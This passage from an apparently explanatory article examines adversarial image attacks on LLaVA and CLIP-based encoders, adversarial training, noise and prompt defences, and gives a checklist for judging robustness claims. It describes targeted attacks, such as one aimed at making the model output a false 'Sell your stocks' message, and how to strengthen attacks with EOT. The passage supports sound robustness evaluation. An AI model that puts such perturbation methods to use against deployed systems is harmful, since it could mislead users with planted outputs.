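This is a large gain, though the model still loses more than half its captioning score at 4/255. The attack used only 100 iterations per run, so a longer attack might lower the scores further.

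The test was stronger for exact outputs. With 10,000 iterations, LLaVA with this version of FARE never produced the target in 150 attempts at either budget, and Schlarmann and colleagues call it "completely robust" to these attacks. But even for this attack, zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. When Malik and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255, targeted attacks on LLaVA with a retrained FARE largely succeeded again.

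A targeted attack that fails can also make the model's answer wrong. In one example at 4/255, the picture shows a skier in a red jacket, and the target is "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". LLaVA with FARE does not output the target, but it describes the attacked image as a man standing in front of a computer screen. Under exact matching, this still counts as robust.

### When adversarial training fails

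Malik and colleagues dropped the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embedding. They used AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder and trained LLaVA on top of it in the usual way, so that the language model could adapt to the encoder. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the model averaged a caption score of 41.6 and a question accuracy of 25.9%, compared with 13.0 and 14.2% for FARE. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on far more adversarial images than FARE, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the requirement.

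They then adversarially trained the connector and the language model, keeping the encoder frozen. The inner attack used the untargeted likelihood loss at 4/255. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the caption score rose to 43.5 and accuracy to 30.2%. Without an attack, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

Three PGD steps in the inner attack gave slightly better results than one or five. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under the ensemble from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because it damaged the encoder's existing robustness.

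The same training failed when the encoder was the original CLIP. The average caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the ensemble, both were about zero. Even under the single attack at 4/255, the budget used in training, the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3.

A plausible reason is that a perturbation of 4/255 can make a frozen encoder produce features unrelated to the picture, and adjusting the later layers cannot recover the lost information. The language model can still lower its training loss by relying less on the image, but that would also hurt its performance on clean images. FARE starts from the same CLIP weights but avoids this problem because its training changes the encoder.

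### Did the attacker know about the defence?

Malik and colleagues also tested a cheaper defence for LLaVA with the original CLIP, which adds random noise to each image before the model sees it. An attack computed without the noise may fail simply because the noise disturbs it. An attacker who knows about the defence would instead look for a perturbation that works on average over the noise $\eta$:

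$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x + \delta + \eta, \, p; \, y)\big]$$

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attack code draws several noise patterns at each step, computes the loss for each, and averages the losses.

Malik and colleagues built EOT into their ensemble, with a noise range that covered the defence's. The defence still raised performance from near zero to a level comparable with that of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. They also found that noise moved the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean ones, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

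So they tested an attacker who knew the defence used noise. However, they say the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they present the noise as a defence for cases where the attacker does not know exactly what happens at inference. If the model draws fresh noise each time, no attacker can know it in advance, so the natural attack is EOT with enough samples. If a defence withstands EOT but fails against a better-informed attacker, the EOT attack may have been too weak.

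The number of noise samples averaged at each step strongly affects how often the estimated gradient has the right sign. If a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and the noise gives individual estimates a standard deviation of 1, a single estimate has the right sign 54% of the time, while an average of 100 has it 84% of the time. A report on a randomised defence should therefore give the number of samples per step and show how the results change as it increases.

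Malik and colleagues also retested a defence that changes the prompt, for example by warning the model that the image may contain an adversarial perturbation. Earlier work had found that this improved robustness, but had tested it against only a single APGD attack. Under the ensemble, the gains for ordinary models were marginal.

### A checklist for reviewing a reported result

These checks assume that the saved images respect the stated budget, which unit errors can prevent.

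| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Did the tester increase the iterations several-fold, at the smallest budget, until the result stopped changing? | Exact-output success on LLaVA at 2/255 was 59.3% after 500 iterations and 100% after 10,000. |
| Did a second solver, or other settings, also fail? | PGD failed on LLaVA for Wang and colleagues, while APGD succeeded in all 150 attempts by Schlarmann and colleagues. |
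| Did the attack use several reference answers or losses and keep the worst result for each image? | LLaVA with the original CLIP kept 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2 under one attack and 0% under the ensemble. |
| Did the hardest images get a run at single precision? | Half precision can round a probability of 0.9998 to 1 and remove the gradient. |
| Does the attack do at least as much damage when the budget grows? | In the single-attack test by Malik and colleagues, TextVQA accuracy rose from 6.2% to 6.5% when the budget doubled. |
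| Does the direct attack do at least as much damage as transferred images? | In *VEAttack*'s tests, FARE scored 48.6 on images computed on itself and 25.1 on images computed on TeCoA. |
| Do the surrogates in a transfer test include a robust encoder? | Images computed on the original CLIP left FARE at 100.4, which made it look immune. |
| Did the attacker know about the defence, and was the attack strong enough to use that knowledge? | Prompt warnings seemed to help under a single attack, but the gain nearly disappeared under the ensemble. |
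| Did anyone read the outputs of failed targeted attacks? | LLaVA with FARE described a skier as a man in front of a computer screen. |
| Does the report give performance without an attack? | Adversarial training on top of the original CLIP cut the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8. |
| Does the claim name the attack and the budget? | FARE was "completely robust" to targeted attacks at 4/255, but they largely succeeded at 8/255. |
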